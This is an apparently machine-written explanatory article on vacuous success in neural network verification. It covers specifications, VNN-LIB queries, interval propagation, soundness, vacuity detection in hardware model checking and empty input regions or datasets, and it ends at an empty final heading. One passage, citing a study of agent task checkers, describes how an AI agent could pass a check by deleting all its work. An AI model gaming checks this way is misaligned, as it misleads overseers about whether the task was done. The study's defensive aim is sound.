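# Preliminary consistency checks and vacuous success in the verification of learned models

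## What a verifier is asked, and what its answer reports

Neural network verification is a branch of formal verification, which proves properties of programs and circuits. It aims to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves in a required way on every input in a stated set. Unlike a test, which runs the network on chosen inputs, a proof covers the whole set, which is usually infinite. The same approach also applies to other learned models, meaning functions or transition models (models that predict a system's next state) whose parameters come from data. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. When it reports that a property "holds", it has found that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output. This can be true for reasons unrelated to the network's behaviour. Preliminary consistency checks test the specification and the model to rule out such reasons before anyone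 relies on the result.

Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can write down mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so verification checks narrower statements. A much-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft in which a network scores five possible manoeuvres. One property requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 when an intruder is more than 55,947 feet away and flying slowly while the system's own aircraft flies fast.

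### The statement and the query

A specification like this one has two parts. The input condition P fixes which inputs are in scope, and the output condition Q fixes what must be true of the network's output on each of them. (Many papers use the words precondition and postcondition.) Writing f for the network, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the verification problem as deciding whether

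for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

Solvers work on the negation. An implication fails in only one way, with its first part true and its second part false, so the statement above is false exactly when

there is an x such that P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false.

Such an x is a counterexample, and the query is whether one exists. The solver returns SAT (satisfiable) if it finds one and UNSAT if it proves that there is none. UNSAT therefore means that the original statement is true of every x, which is why verifiers translate UNSAT as "holds" and SAT as "violated". A solver may also give up and return "unknown".

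Papers differ on whether Q stands for the wanted behaviour or its negation, which makes the literature awkward to read. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) defines a query as a triple of a network, an input property P and an output property Q. The query is SAT when some input satisfies P and the network's output for it satisfies Q. Q there describes the unwanted behaviour. If Q instead describes the wanted behaviour, the same query is "P and not Q".

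### A braking network

A network small enough to work through by hand will make this concrete. It has two inputs, the distance x0 to an obstacle and the vehicle's speed x1, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and two outputs:

- y0 = ReLU(x1 − x0), the score for "brake"
- y1 = ReLU(x0 + 0.5), the score for "continue"

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into 0. The vehicle takes the action with the higher score. (Training would produce less tidy coefficients than these, but a verifier would treat them in the same way.)

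The property is that the vehicle brakes when the obstacle is near and the speed is high. P is the box with x0 in [0, 0.2] and x1 in [0.8, 1], and Q is y0 > y1. The query is whether any input in the box gives y0 ≤ y1, which is the negation of Q, so a tie counts as a violation.

The property is false because the box contains the input (0.2, 0.8), where "brake" scores 0.6 and "continue" scores 0.7, so the vehicle drives on. In the middle of the box, at (0.1, 0.9), "brake" scores higher, as it should, with 0.8 against 0.6 for "continue".

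The property fails across a region of the box, not just at one corner point. Both ReLUs receive positive inputs everywhere in the box, so y0 − y1 equals x1 − 2·x0 − 0.5 there, and the property fails wherever x1 ≤ 2·x0 + 0.5. Within the box, that region is a triangle with corners at (0.15, 0.8), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.9), which covers one sixteenth of the area. Ten test points picked at random from the box would all miss it slightly more than half the time.

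### Unequal evidence

A SAT answer comes with an input, which anyone who has the network can run through it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of the field's annual competition do this. They ran the network on each tool's submitted counterexamples in one fixed software environment and checked the results against the original conditions, ignoring any output values the tool had supplied. If two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to produce a valid counterexample. This check exposes faults quickly. A new verifier called Agate had a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples, and the organisers recorded 955 of its results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

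An UNSAT answer comes with no input to run through the network. It is a claim about every input in the box, so running the network on a few of them could refute it but never confirm it. A solver could in principle write out its reasoning for an independent program to check, and research on such proofs is growing, but Ladner and colleagues list requiring them in VNN-COMP only as a longer-term goal. For now, an UNSAT answer rests largely on trust in the tool. In the competition's regular track, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, returned 1,182 SAT and 1,982 UNSAT answers, so more than three in five of these answers had no input attached. Even a fully checked proof would show only that the query as written has no solution.

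### The two files

Verifiers usually receive the problem as two files. The first holds the network, its operations and its weights, in a format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). The second holds the query, in a language called VNN-LIB. For the braking network the assertions in the second file come to this:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 0.2))
(assert (>= X_1 0.8))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
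(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The operators come first, so the last line means y0 ≤ y1. The first four lines are P and the last is the negation of Q, which whoever writes the file has to work out by hand, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. The file therefore describes a counterexample. VNN-COMP reads its specification files the same way and counts a property as proven when its file is unsatisfiable.

These lines don't describe the network. VNN-LIB is a subset of SMT-LIB, a general language for constraint solvers. According to *DNNV* (2021), which presents a framework for running different verifiers on the same problem, names of the form X_i implicitly stand for the network's inputs and names of the form Y_i for its outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, say that the network is kept separate deliberately. This lets people verify the file they deploy, whereas an SMT-LIB query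 would have to contain a re-encoded copy of the network. The drawback is that neither file specifies a complete problem on its own. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. The new version adds explicit declarations of inputs and outputs and fixes several defects in the first.

### How a verifier reaches a verdict

One family of methods turns the whole problem into constraints. Albarghouthi shows the translation node by node. A ReLU becomes a pair of conditionals (if its input is positive, the output equals the input; if not, the output is 0), and the solver joins these to P and the negation of Q. This gives a formula of linear inequalities connected by "and", "or" and "not". The solver picks a combination of inequalities that would make the formula true, then checks by linear programming whether any numbers satisfy them all at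 once. If none do, it excludes that combination and tries another, until it finds one that works (SAT) or has none left (UNSAT). The braking network has two ReLUs and so four combinations of on and off. Only "both on" is possible in the box, which leaves the single inequality x1 − x0 ≤ x0 + 0.5 alongside the four bounds. The point (0.2, 0.8) satisfies all five, so the answer is SAT. Larger networks are harder to check because each additional ReLU can double the number of combinations.

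Interval bound propagation avoids the case analysis by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. It adds two ranges by adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends. It subtracts a range by negating it, which turns [a, b] into [−b, −a], and adding the result. It applies a ReLU to a range by applying it to both ends. The arithmetic for the braking box is as follows.

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
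|---|---|---|
| x1 − x0 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| y0 = ReLU(x1 − x0) | 0.6 | 1 |
| x0 + 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| y1 = ReLU(x0 + 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| y0 − y1 | 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |

Proving that y0 > y1 requires a lower bound above 0 in the last row. The bound is −0.1, so the method does not prove it. With a smaller box, where x1 is in [0.95, 1], the lower bounds would be 0.75 for y0 and 0.05 for y0 − y1, and the method would correctly report "holds".

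But −0.1 does not show that the property is false either. Interval arithmetic does not track which input produced which value, so its bounds can be too wide. For instance, y0 + y1 equals x1 + 0.5 throughout the original box and stays within [1.3, 1.5], but interval arithmetic gives [1.1, 1.7]. The lower bound for y0 − y1 happens to be exact, because the smallest y0 and the largest y1 occur at the same corner, but the calculation does not show this. A verifier that stopped here would have to answer "unknown", so practical tools go further. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, first searches for a counterexample and computes bounds, tighter than those from plain intervals, only if the search fails. The leading tools also split the problem into smaller pieces and bound each piece separately, which is called branch and bound.

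### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports "holds" when the query has a counterexample. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches one of the two definite verdicts. Interval propagation on its own is sound, because its ranges contain every output the network can produce, but it is incomplete, as the braking box example showed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research agency CEA, whose developers claim it is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. Completeness does not guarantee a verdict within a fixed time limit. When the proposer of one 2026 benchmark ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties of image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each, 2,994 runs timed out.

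Some tools give up soundness instead. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, samples inputs, searches for the extreme outputs, and answers UNSAT if the range it finds contains no violation. That range may be too narrow, so its developer describes the UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". A cruder tool of this kind that drew ten random samples from the braking box could easily miss the triangle and report "holds".

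Rounding also complicates the definition. Many solvers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds at every step, and Roy and colleagues point out that these solvers are not sound for the network as executed. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB still allows real-number reasoning if whoever writes the query marks it as real-valued and so accepts the risk. Rounding hardly matters for the braking network, because at (0.2, 0.8) "continue" wins by 0.1, a thousand times the discrepancy in output values that the 2026 competition tolerated.

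A verifier's soundness is defined only for "the query it was given". Given the five assertions above and the braking network, a sound verifier can answer only "violated" or "unknown". If a run on this property ends in "holds", either the verifier is unsound or it received a different problem. Anyone who accepts that verdict has a false assurance about a vehicle that does not brake at (0.2, 0.8).

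## What it means for a check to pass vacuously

Suppose someone writing the braking query typed 2.0 instead of 0.0 as the lower bound on x0 and left the upper bound at 0.2. No number is both at least 2 and at most 0.2, so no input is in scope and a sound verifier can never find a violation. If it finishes, it reports "holds", even though the network still drives on at (0.2, 0.8). The verdict would be the same if all the network's weights were zero, or if the property required the vehicle to continue instead of braking. The verdict is still correct, because no input in scope has an output that violates Q.

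### Vacuous truth

Logicians call an "if A then B" statement vacuously true when A is false. In classical logic, which solvers use, such a statement can be false only if A is true. "Every A is a B" works the same way, because it means that if something is an A, it is also a B. Someone who has never owned a boat can truthfully say both that all their boats are red and that all their boats are blue, because these claims would conflict only if they had a boat.

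Verifiers depend on this convention, which programming languages also follow. In Python, for example, asking whether all the items in an empty list are true gives the answer True. The solver could rule out three of the braking network's four on/off combinations because a combination that no input produces contains no counterexample, which is itself a vacuous truth. Branch and bound also needs the convention, because splitting a problem can leave empty pieces, and each of these has to count as proved. Empty pieces do no harm as long as all the pieces together still cover the inputs that someone cares about, which they can't do if the whole problem is empty.

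### Vacuity in hardware verification

Vacuity became a technical subject in model checking, a method that hardware engineers use to test a design against a formula by exploring every state the design can reach. The formulas describe sequences of events, so they need operators for time. In linear temporal logic, G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, use the field's stock example:

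G(req → F ready)

A formula might state that every request is eventually followed by a ready signal. This formula passes vacuously in a design where no request can ever arrive, perhaps because someone left the request line unconnected. Ben-David and Kupferman point out that most model checkers return a counterexample when a formula fails but nothing further when it holds. The engineer therefore can't tell from a pass whether the design answers its requests or never receives any.

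Beatty and Bryant had already called this antecedent failure, the antecedent being the "if" part of an implication. Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, a group at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, generalised the idea and automated the detection in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), and published a fuller version in 2001. For each formula of a certain class, their method builds a second formula, and the original passes vacuously exactly when the design satisfies both. In the request example, the second formula is G(¬req), "no request ever arrives". If the design does not satisfy it, the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a run in which a request does arrive. This run is called a witness, and it gives the engineer a concrete case in which the original formula had something to test.

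Beer and colleagues also reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the design's surroundings. The 20% figure is an estimate from several years of practical experience at the laboratory, not a controlled count. It comes from 1990s hardware, so it gives no rate for neural networks, but it does suggest that professionals made this mistake routinely.

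### Replacing part of a formula by true and by false

Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended vacuity detection to more expressive logics, and much of the later work starts from their definition. Let M be the system and φ the formula. A part ψ of φ does not affect φ in M if replacing ψ with any other formula does not change whether M satisfies φ. M satisfies φ vacuously if M satisfies φ and at least one part of φ does not affect φ in M.

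"Whatever formula" covers infinitely many replacements, but checking "true" and "false" is enough when ψ occurs only once. Making ψ true more often can then only help φ or only hurt it, depending on how many negations ψ sits under, so if φ comes out the same at these two extremes, it comes out the same for everything in between. One of the two replacements makes φ as hard to satisfy as possible, and since φ already holds, only that one needs checking. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if strengthened.

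In the request formula, replacing "ready" by true gives a formula that can't fail. Replacing it by false requires every request to lead to something impossible, so the formula is equivalent to G(¬req), meaning that no request ever occurs. For "req", the replacement that makes the formula harder to satisfy is true, which gives G(F ready), meaning that ready signals keep coming forever. The examples below show how three small designs that satisfy the original formula fare under these replacements.

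| Design | G(¬req) | G(F ready) | Part that does not affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected: no request arrives and no ready signal comes | true | false | ready |
| Timer: requests arrive, and a ready signal comes every third step regardless | false | true | req |
| On demand: a ready signal comes only after a request, and requests may stop | false | false | neither |

The disconnected design would still pass the check if someone removed the circuit that produces the ready signal. The timer design answers its requests, but it would send the same signals without them. Only the on-demand design passes non-vacuously. The definition counts both of the others as vacuous, which later caused trouble because engineers care about them very differently.

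When each part of the formula occurs only once, the test takes little computation, roughly one extra run of the model checker per part. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and true/false test to discard vacuous properties that a language model writes for computer chips. In the paper's own comparison, none of eleven earlier approaches checked for vacuity.

The definition also depends on how the formula is written, a weakness that *Semantic Vacuity* (2015) criticises. For example, the formula F p means "p is true now or at some later moment". In a system where p is true at the start, replacing p by false makes the formula fail, so the pass is not vacuous. The same condition can also be written as "p is true now, or F p is true at the next moment". Replacing everything after the "or" by false leaves "p is true now", which still holds, so the pass counts as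 vacuous. *Semantic Vacuity* proposes a definition based on meaning instead, and notes that no definition of vacuity is universally accepted.

### Vacuous success for a network

In a specification of the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", replacing Q with false gives "no input satisfies P". The network f does not appear in this statement, which is why changing the weights made no difference to the mistyped query.

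Replacing P with true leaves "Q(f(x)) for every input". A second network could compute y0 as ReLU(x0 + x1 + 1) and keep y1 as it was. "Brake" would then win by x1 + 0.5 for all inputs between 0 and 1, whether or not an obstacle is near. The braking property holds and P makes no difference to it, so the pass is vacuous by Kupferman and Vardi's definition. Yet the network does brake throughout the box, which is what the specification was meant to establish. With this network the vehicle would never move, but detecting that fault requires a different property.

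Anyone deciding whether to rely on a verdict therefore needs to distinguish these two passes. Vacuous success is a "holds" verdict that is logically correct but does not depend on the behaviour the specification was written to test. By this definition, the mistyped query passes vacuously and the always-braking network does not. No program can fully apply the definition, because it depends on what someone intended to test. But a program can replace Q with false and rerun the check, which catches every case where nothing is in scope.

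### Assumption, obligation or error

The model can be at fault as well as the input condition. Let W be the claim that the model and the specification are well-formed and fit together. For the braking network, W includes the condition that there are two inputs and two outputs, so that every name in the query refers to something. W can enter the statement as an assumption:

W implies (for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))).

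Or it can enter as an obligation, along with the requirement that something is in scope:

W, and some x satisfies P, and for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

Suppose an export error leaves only the "brake" output in the network file, which makes W false. The assumption version is an implication whose first part is false, so it is true and the tool reports "holds". The obligation version joins its parts with "and", so one false part makes it false. When W is true and P has inputs, the two versions always agree, so an engineer who tests them only on sound files will see no difference.

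| Situation | W as an assumption | W as an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| W true, inputs in scope, no counterexample | true | true |
| W true, inputs in scope, a counterexample exists | false | false |
| W true, nothing in scope | true | false |
| W false | true | false |

It is easy to put "W implies" in front of a specification by accident, though hardly anyone would do it on purpose. The solver looks for an input that meets every assertion in a query, so each new assertion narrows the search. If a careful programmer adds "the network has two outputs" as an assertion, the solver can return UNSAT just because the network doesn't have two outputs. An obligation needs a separate query with a different expected result. To establish that something is in scope, the tool runs the solver on P alone, which should return SAT, and only then on "P and not Q", which should return UNSAT. One query can't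 check both, because it can't return both results.

Wright (2021) described a case of this on the mailing list for TLA+, a language for specifying systems. In TLA+ the description of a system is itself a formula, and the model checker tests whether that formula implies a given property. Wright's system was meant to sort a list, and the checker accepted a property that he thought should fail. Hillel Wayne found that the description included two extra conditions, one requiring the list to eventually become sorted in ascending order and the other in descending order. No behaviour of the system met both, so the description was equivalent to "false", which implies everything. Wayne's remedy was to remove both conditions, because they stated what the system would achieve, whereas the description should state how it works.

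The same mistake occurs in ordinary checking programs. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) examines programs that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. In one task, the agent had to repair a set of accounts, and the program tested that debits equalled credits and that every transaction had a category. An agent that deleted all the transactions would pass, since zero equals zero and an empty list has no uncategorised items. Another program looked for invented legal citations using a search pattern built from a list of known law reports. It couldn't detect a citation to a report missing from the list, so it found nothing to check and passed the document. Bhardwaj and colleagues counted 47 such faults in their own published catalogue of tasks, so the figure doesn't show how common these faults are in the field. They propose that a check must first establish that the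 thing it examines is there. For the accounts, they also required every original transaction to remain, because a check for an empty list would miss an agent that deleted only some transactions.

Turning W into an obligation makes "y0 > y1" count as false when the network has no second output, even though it is meaningless because nothing is called y1. Philosophers faced the same choice over "the present king of France is bald". Bertrand Russell took the sentence to assert, among other things, that France has a king, so he counted it as false. P. F. Strawson replied that the sentence presupposes a king, and that without one the question of its truth does not arise. A verifier can implement Strawson's view by testing W before it calls the solver and returning an error instead of a verdict if W is false.

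An engineer might check the faulty one-output file against two properties, "the vehicle brakes" and "the vehicle does not brake". If W is an assumption, both properties hold. If W is an obligation, both fail, and the engineer could easily conclude that the network behaves erratically. If violating W is an error, neither property gets a verdict, and the error directs the engineer to the file, where the fault is. An error therefore suits W. The requirement that some input satisfies P works better as an obligation, because a specification with an empty input condition still has a meaning and is true.

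Errors help only if the surrounding software stops when they occur. Build systems decide whether to continue by reading each program's exit code, where zero means success. The audit tool that Bhardwaj and colleagues released returns a failure code both when a check fails and when the tool can't carry out a check. Otherwise, the build would continue as if the check had passed.

### Unsound verifiers, tautologies and wrong specifications

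Vacuous success differs from an unsound verifier's error, though the two are easy to confuse because both produce a "holds" that nobody should trust. An unsound verifier gives a wrong answer to its query, which a second tool or a genuine counterexample can expose. Neither can expose the mistake in the mistyped braking query, because no counterexample exists and every sound verifier that reaches a verdict will return "holds". Agreement between tools is evidence that they answered the query correctly, but it doesn't show that the query was typed correctly.

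Verification researchers judge whether a verifier is sound by comparing it with its query, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues compare a check with the purpose of the task. Their theorem, headed "Vacuity is unsoundness", shows that if a check accepts an empty result, an agent can pass by deleting its work. By their standard, the whole procedure of writing and running the mistyped query is unsound, although the solver made no mistake.

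A tautological specification is true of every model. If Q were "y0 > y1 or y0 ≤ y1", every network with two real-valued outputs would pass vacuously. The formula G(req → F ready) is not a tautology, since a design that ignores a request violates it, but it can still pass vacuously in particular designs. An engineer can find a tautology before any system exists, but can find the fault in the disconnected design only once there is a design to examine. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* examines vacuity in the formulas themselves and remarks that it isn't clear how to define it without a system.

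The distinction between a vacuous pass and a tautology is less clear for network specifications. The precondition P usually concerns inputs alone, so if no input satisfies it, the specification is true of every network and is itself a tautology. Searching for an input that satisfies P exposes that fault, but it doesn't expose the fault in a postcondition Q such as "y0 > y1 or y0 ≤ y1", because the box contains plenty of inputs. Replacing one part of Q at a time with "false" doesn't help much either. Without "y0 > y1", the remaining "y0 ≤ y1" fails in the middle of the braking box, and without "y0 ≤ y1", the remaining "y0 > y1" fails at (0.2, 0.8), so both parts seem to matter. Finding the fault requires checking whether any pair of output values could violate Q, regardless of the network.

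A specification can also be wrong even if it is satisfiable and capable of failing. Suppose someone enters 0.95 instead of 0.8 as the lower bound on speed. The property holds for that smaller box, as interval propagation showed, and the pass depends on the network, since a network that drove on at (0.1, 0.97) would fail. But the result covers fewer inputs than the requirement does. It misses the triangle where the vehicle fails to brake, because that triangle only reaches a speed of 0.9. W is true and P has many witnesses, so the only way to catch the mistake is to compare the numbers in the file with the requirement they came from.

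### Vacuous passes that someone intended

A vacuous pass does not always indicate a mistake, which is the main objection to checking for vacuity. Ben-David and Kupferman discuss a formula for traffic lights, G(car → F green), which requires that whenever a car approaches, the light eventually turns green. Many lights turn green on a fixed schedule whether or not a car is waiting. These lights satisfy the stronger formula G(F green), so the pass is vacuous under the replacement test, as it was for the timer design. The engineer has made no mistake, because the formula comes from a general list that has to suit every kind of light, including lights that wait for a car. Engineers who see many false alarms like this start to ignore vacuity reports. Ben-David and Kupferman add that some tools report only particular kinds of vacuity to avoid frustrating their users.

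Researchers have tried to separate the vacuous passes that matter from the rest. *Temporal antecedent failure* focuses on extending antecedent failure to formulas about time, on the grounds that in practice these cases always reveal a problem. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, in *Vacuity in practice*, give another reason to be selective: some definitions of vacuity take so much computation that a user may wait a long time for uninteresting results.

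Ben-David and Kupferman prefer to rank vacuous passes by how suspicious they are. They imagine a random run in which each signal is on or off with equal probability at every step, and ask how likely the stronger formula is to hold. The chance of seeing no request in n steps is 1 in 2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so G(¬req) has probability 0. The ready signal almost certainly keeps recurring, so G(F ready) has probability 1. The less likely the stronger formula, the more suspicious it is that a real design satisfies it. An engineer with time to investigate only one alarm should therefore choose the missing requests. Ben-David and Kupferman don't dismiss the low-ranked passes, which can reveal a regularity in the design that its engineers did not know about.

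Ranking works well for traffic lights but not for cases where nothing is in scope by design. Suppose a manufacturer keeps one list of requirements for all its vehicles, and the list includes the braking property for speeds from 0.8 to 1. One vehicle is a shuttle with a limiter that keeps its speed below 0.5. When the engineers add the shuttle's limit to P, no input remains and the property passes vacuously. This is purely antecedent failure, and everyone involved expected it. Treating the result as a failure would delay the shuttle over a situation it can't get into, and would tempt somebody to delete the requirement or switch off the check.

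It is better to report the result separately, as a property with no inputs in scope, and to include the reason for expecting none. If the shuttle's next version can reach 0.9, speeds from 0.8 to 0.9 will come into scope. All of the braking network's failures lie in that range, but someone reading only "holds" in the record would not know that nobody had tested the braking there.

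## Input conditions that no input satisfies

The shuttle's engineers knowingly made P unsatisfiable by adding a speed limit. The same can happen by accident when someone swaps two numbers, combines constraints that exclude each other, or gives the verifier an empty data file. Such conditions are unsatisfiable for every network. Others are unsatisfiable only for a particular network because they refer to its outputs, and these take more work to find.

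### Swapped bounds

Suppose the author of the braking query swaps the two bounds on x0, so that x0 must be at least 0.2 and at most 0. A constraint solver puts the input bounds in the same list of constraints as the network's equations and the negated property, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) illustrates with a toy network. The two bounds on x0 contradict each other, so the list is infeasible and the solver correctly returns UNSAT. That result alone doesn't identify which constraints were responsible.

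Interval propagation behaves differently because it applies its arithmetic to any pair of numbers it receives. The table gives the results for the correct box, the swapped box and the earlier typing error, which set the lower bound on x0 to 2.0.

| Quantity | x0 from 0 to 0.2 | x0 from 0.2 to 0 | x0 from 2.0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | [0.6, 1] | [0.8, 0.8] | [0.6, 0] |
| y1 | [0.5, 0.7] | [0.7, 0.5] | [2.5, 0.7] |
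| y0 − y1 | [−0.1, 0.5] | [0.3, 0.1] | [−0.1, −2.5] |

With the bounds swapped, the lower bound for y0 − y1 is 0.3. Because this is above 0, a tool that doesn't check the bounds reports "holds" for a property that is false on the intended box. The 0.3 is the network's true margin at (0, 0.8), where "brake" scores 0.8 and "continue" scores 0.5. Swapping the bounds makes the calculation use this corner instead of the worst one, (0.2, 0.8), and the tool presents the result as a guarantee for the whole box.

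The box in the last column is also empty, but the calculation again gives −0.1, because the lower bound for y0 − y1 depends on the upper end of x0, which the typing error didn't change. The tool would return "unknown". A tool that also treated a negative upper bound as proof that every input violates the property would return "violated", even though the box contains no input that could serve as a counterexample. So this method doesn't reliably return "holds" for an empty box, because the verdict depends on which numbers are wrong.

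Both faulty columns end with a lower bound above the upper bound, which a tool could check for. But the reversal does not always reach the output. The swapped query gives y0 the range [0.8, 0.8], which looks like an ordinary single value, and a ReLU turns any reversed range with two negative ends into [0, 0]. It is therefore safer to compare the input bounds before propagation.

Sampling can produce the opposite verdict. A common way to pick a random value is to add a random fraction of the upper bound minus the lower bound to the lower bound. With a lower bound of 0.2 and an upper bound of 0, this gives values between 0 and 0.2, which is the range the author meant. A tool that samples this way may well land in the triangle where the vehicle drives on and answer "violated". Its counterexample shows the author a real problem but is invalid for the query, because no x0 is both at least 0.2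 and at most 0. If another tool answered "holds", the 2025 competition rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe would deduct 150 points from the tool that answered "violated".

### What formats and tools document

The VNN-LIB standard allows an empty input region. Under the definitions that Roy and colleagues give for version 2.0, a query with swapped bounds is well-formed and its answer is UNSAT. The type rules reject an assertion that compares numbers of different types or uses an index outside an input's declared shape. They also reject an assertion with no variables, such as one requiring 1 to be at most 0, but only because a comparison takes its type from its variables. "X is at least 0.2" and "X is at most 0" each contain a variable, so both pass, even though no value of X satisfies both.

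Documentation for other interfaces also focuses on shapes. MathWorks' *estimateNetworkOutputBounds* is the reference page for a MATLAB function that computes output ranges from an array of lower bounds and an array of upper bounds. It requires the two arrays to have the same size and format, but it does not require the upper bounds to be at least as large as the lower bounds.

Linear-program solvers, which some verifiers call internally, handle contradictory bounds differently. A sample file on Hackage, an archive of Haskell software, records how four of them responded to a variable that had to be at least 0 and at most minus infinity. Two treated the line as an error in the file. GLPK rejected the upper bound as invalid, and lpsolve reported that one bound contradicted another. The other two returned a result for the mathematical problem, which was "infeasible" from SCIP and "infeasible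 or unbounded" from Gurobi. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the verifier nnenum uses GLPK by default and NeuralSAT uses Gurobi. The sample file doesn't establish what either verifier does with a swapped pair of bounds, because each reads the bounds itself before it calls the solver, and GLPK's error was specifically about the infinite bound.

Software that runs a solver may not distinguish an UNSAT result caused by an empty input region from one that shows the property holds. The CAISAR platform, for example, lets engineers write specifications in a richer language and sends them to several verifiers. Its source code, hosted by Frama-C, translates "unsat" from the verifier Marabou into "valid". None of the other outcomes (invalid, timeout, unknown and failure) is specific to an empty region, so that case is also reported as "valid".

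### Constraints that conflict only in combination

Comparing each variable's lower and upper bounds catches a swapped pair but not a conflict between separate constraints. Suppose an engineer wants to restrict the braking property to situations where the vehicle can still stop, and expresses this as x0 ≥ x1, where x0 is the distance and x1 is the speed. The bounds on x0 (0 to 0.2) and x1 (0.8 to 1) are each in the right order, but no input satisfies both them and the new constraint, because x0 would have to be at least 0.8.

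Optimisation software finds many such conflicts in a stage called presolve, before its main algorithm starts. AMPL's *Debugging Model Infeasibility* describes how presolve turns each constraint on a single variable into a bound, drops constraints that can never matter, and derives new bounds from constraints on several variables. If a derived bound contradicts a declared one, the problem is infeasible. In the braking example, presolve would derive x0 ≥ 0.8, which contradicts the declared limit of 0.2.

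Deducing bounds from one constraint at a time misses some conflicts. Suppose three inputs, each between 0 and 1, must have a sum of at least 1.6 and at most 1.4. The first requirement implies that each input is at least −0.4, since the other two sum to at most 2. The second implies that each is at most 1.4. Neither tightens the original bounds of 0 and 1, even though no three numbers satisfy both requirements. Solving a linear program that includes all the constraints detects the conflict.

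Sometimes one of the conflicting constraints doesn't appear in the file. In *Infeasible Model*, a Gurobi user named Tom asked why the solver rejected a small group of constraints that x = 5 seemed to satisfy. The constraints amounted to z = x − 9.997, y = x − 5 and −1 ≤ y ≤ 1. The official reply explained that a variable with no stated lower bound has a lower bound of 0 in that file format. So z had to be at least 0, which made x at least 9.997 and y at least 4.997, above its limit of 1. Similarly, if a verifier wrote a query in this format that required an input to be below −0.5 but didn't state a lower bound, no input would satisfy the query.

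Robustness properties also combine conditions. They require a network's answer to stay the same when an input changes slightly, by at most ε per pixel if the input is an image. Specifications usually add that the changed image must still be valid. In Cordeiro and colleagues' examples for CAISAR and for Vehicle, another specification language, each pixel must be within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. For a given original image, some input satisfies these conditions only if every pixel can meet both.

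Input conditions can contradict each other when the data are on a different scale from the one the conditions assume. Suppose the conditions require each pixel to be at least 0 and within ε of its original value, but a program prepares images by subtracting 0.13 from each pixel and dividing by 0.31. A black pixel then becomes about −0.42. With ε at 0.375, the value in the CAISAR manual's Frama-C example, that pixel may range from about −0.79 to −0.04, which is entirely below 0. Every pixel has to satisfy the conditions, so if an image has even one black pixel, no version of it satisfies them, and the image passes as "robust" whatever the network does.

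In that case, the verifier's input depends on how the program combines the two ranges. If the program takes the larger of the two lower ends and the smaller of the two upper ends, it produces a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of −0.04. These bounds are swapped even though nobody typed them in the wrong order, and interval propagation will treat them as it treated the braking query. If the program instead forces both ends of the pixel's range into the interval from 0 to 1, it gets [0, 0]. This is a valid range containing one value, but that value is 0.42 away from the original pixel, so the region is no longer empty but lies more than ε from the image. A check for emptiness therefore has to run on the original conditions, before any such repair.

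### Datasets with no rows

Nobody can write a formula for "images the network will receive in use". Cordeiro and colleagues explain that specifications therefore usually approximate this set with the union of small regions around the items in a dataset. If the dataset is empty, so is the union, and any statement about every image in it is vacuously true.

The CAISAR manual's example reads a file of test images and sets as its goal that the network is robust around every row. In one commit of the source code on Frama-C, CAISAR takes the size of a dataset from the number of lines in its file, so a file with no lines gives a dataset of size 0. Cordeiro and colleagues give a Vehicle example that declares n images and n labels and lets the software infer n from the files. This catches a mismatch such as 100 images with 99 labels, because no single n fits both. If both files are empty, n = 0 fits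 both, and the property becomes an empty list of results, none of which is false.

An empty dataset file can also pass safety checks. Vehicle can cache its queries and results, along with a hash (a short fingerprint) of each network and dataset. According to Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, its "validate" command recomputes the hashes and exits with an error if any has changed. If the dataset was empty on the first run and is still empty, its hash matches and validation succeeds.

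Filtering can also remove rows. People who measure robustness often drop the images that a network misclassifies, since it makes little sense to ask whether a wrong answer is stable. If a network misclassifies every image, none remain, and the claim that all remaining images are robust is vacuously true. The number of remaining rows depends on the network, so detecting this problem requires counting the rows after filtering, not the lines in the original file.

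### Properties that apply only when the network is confident

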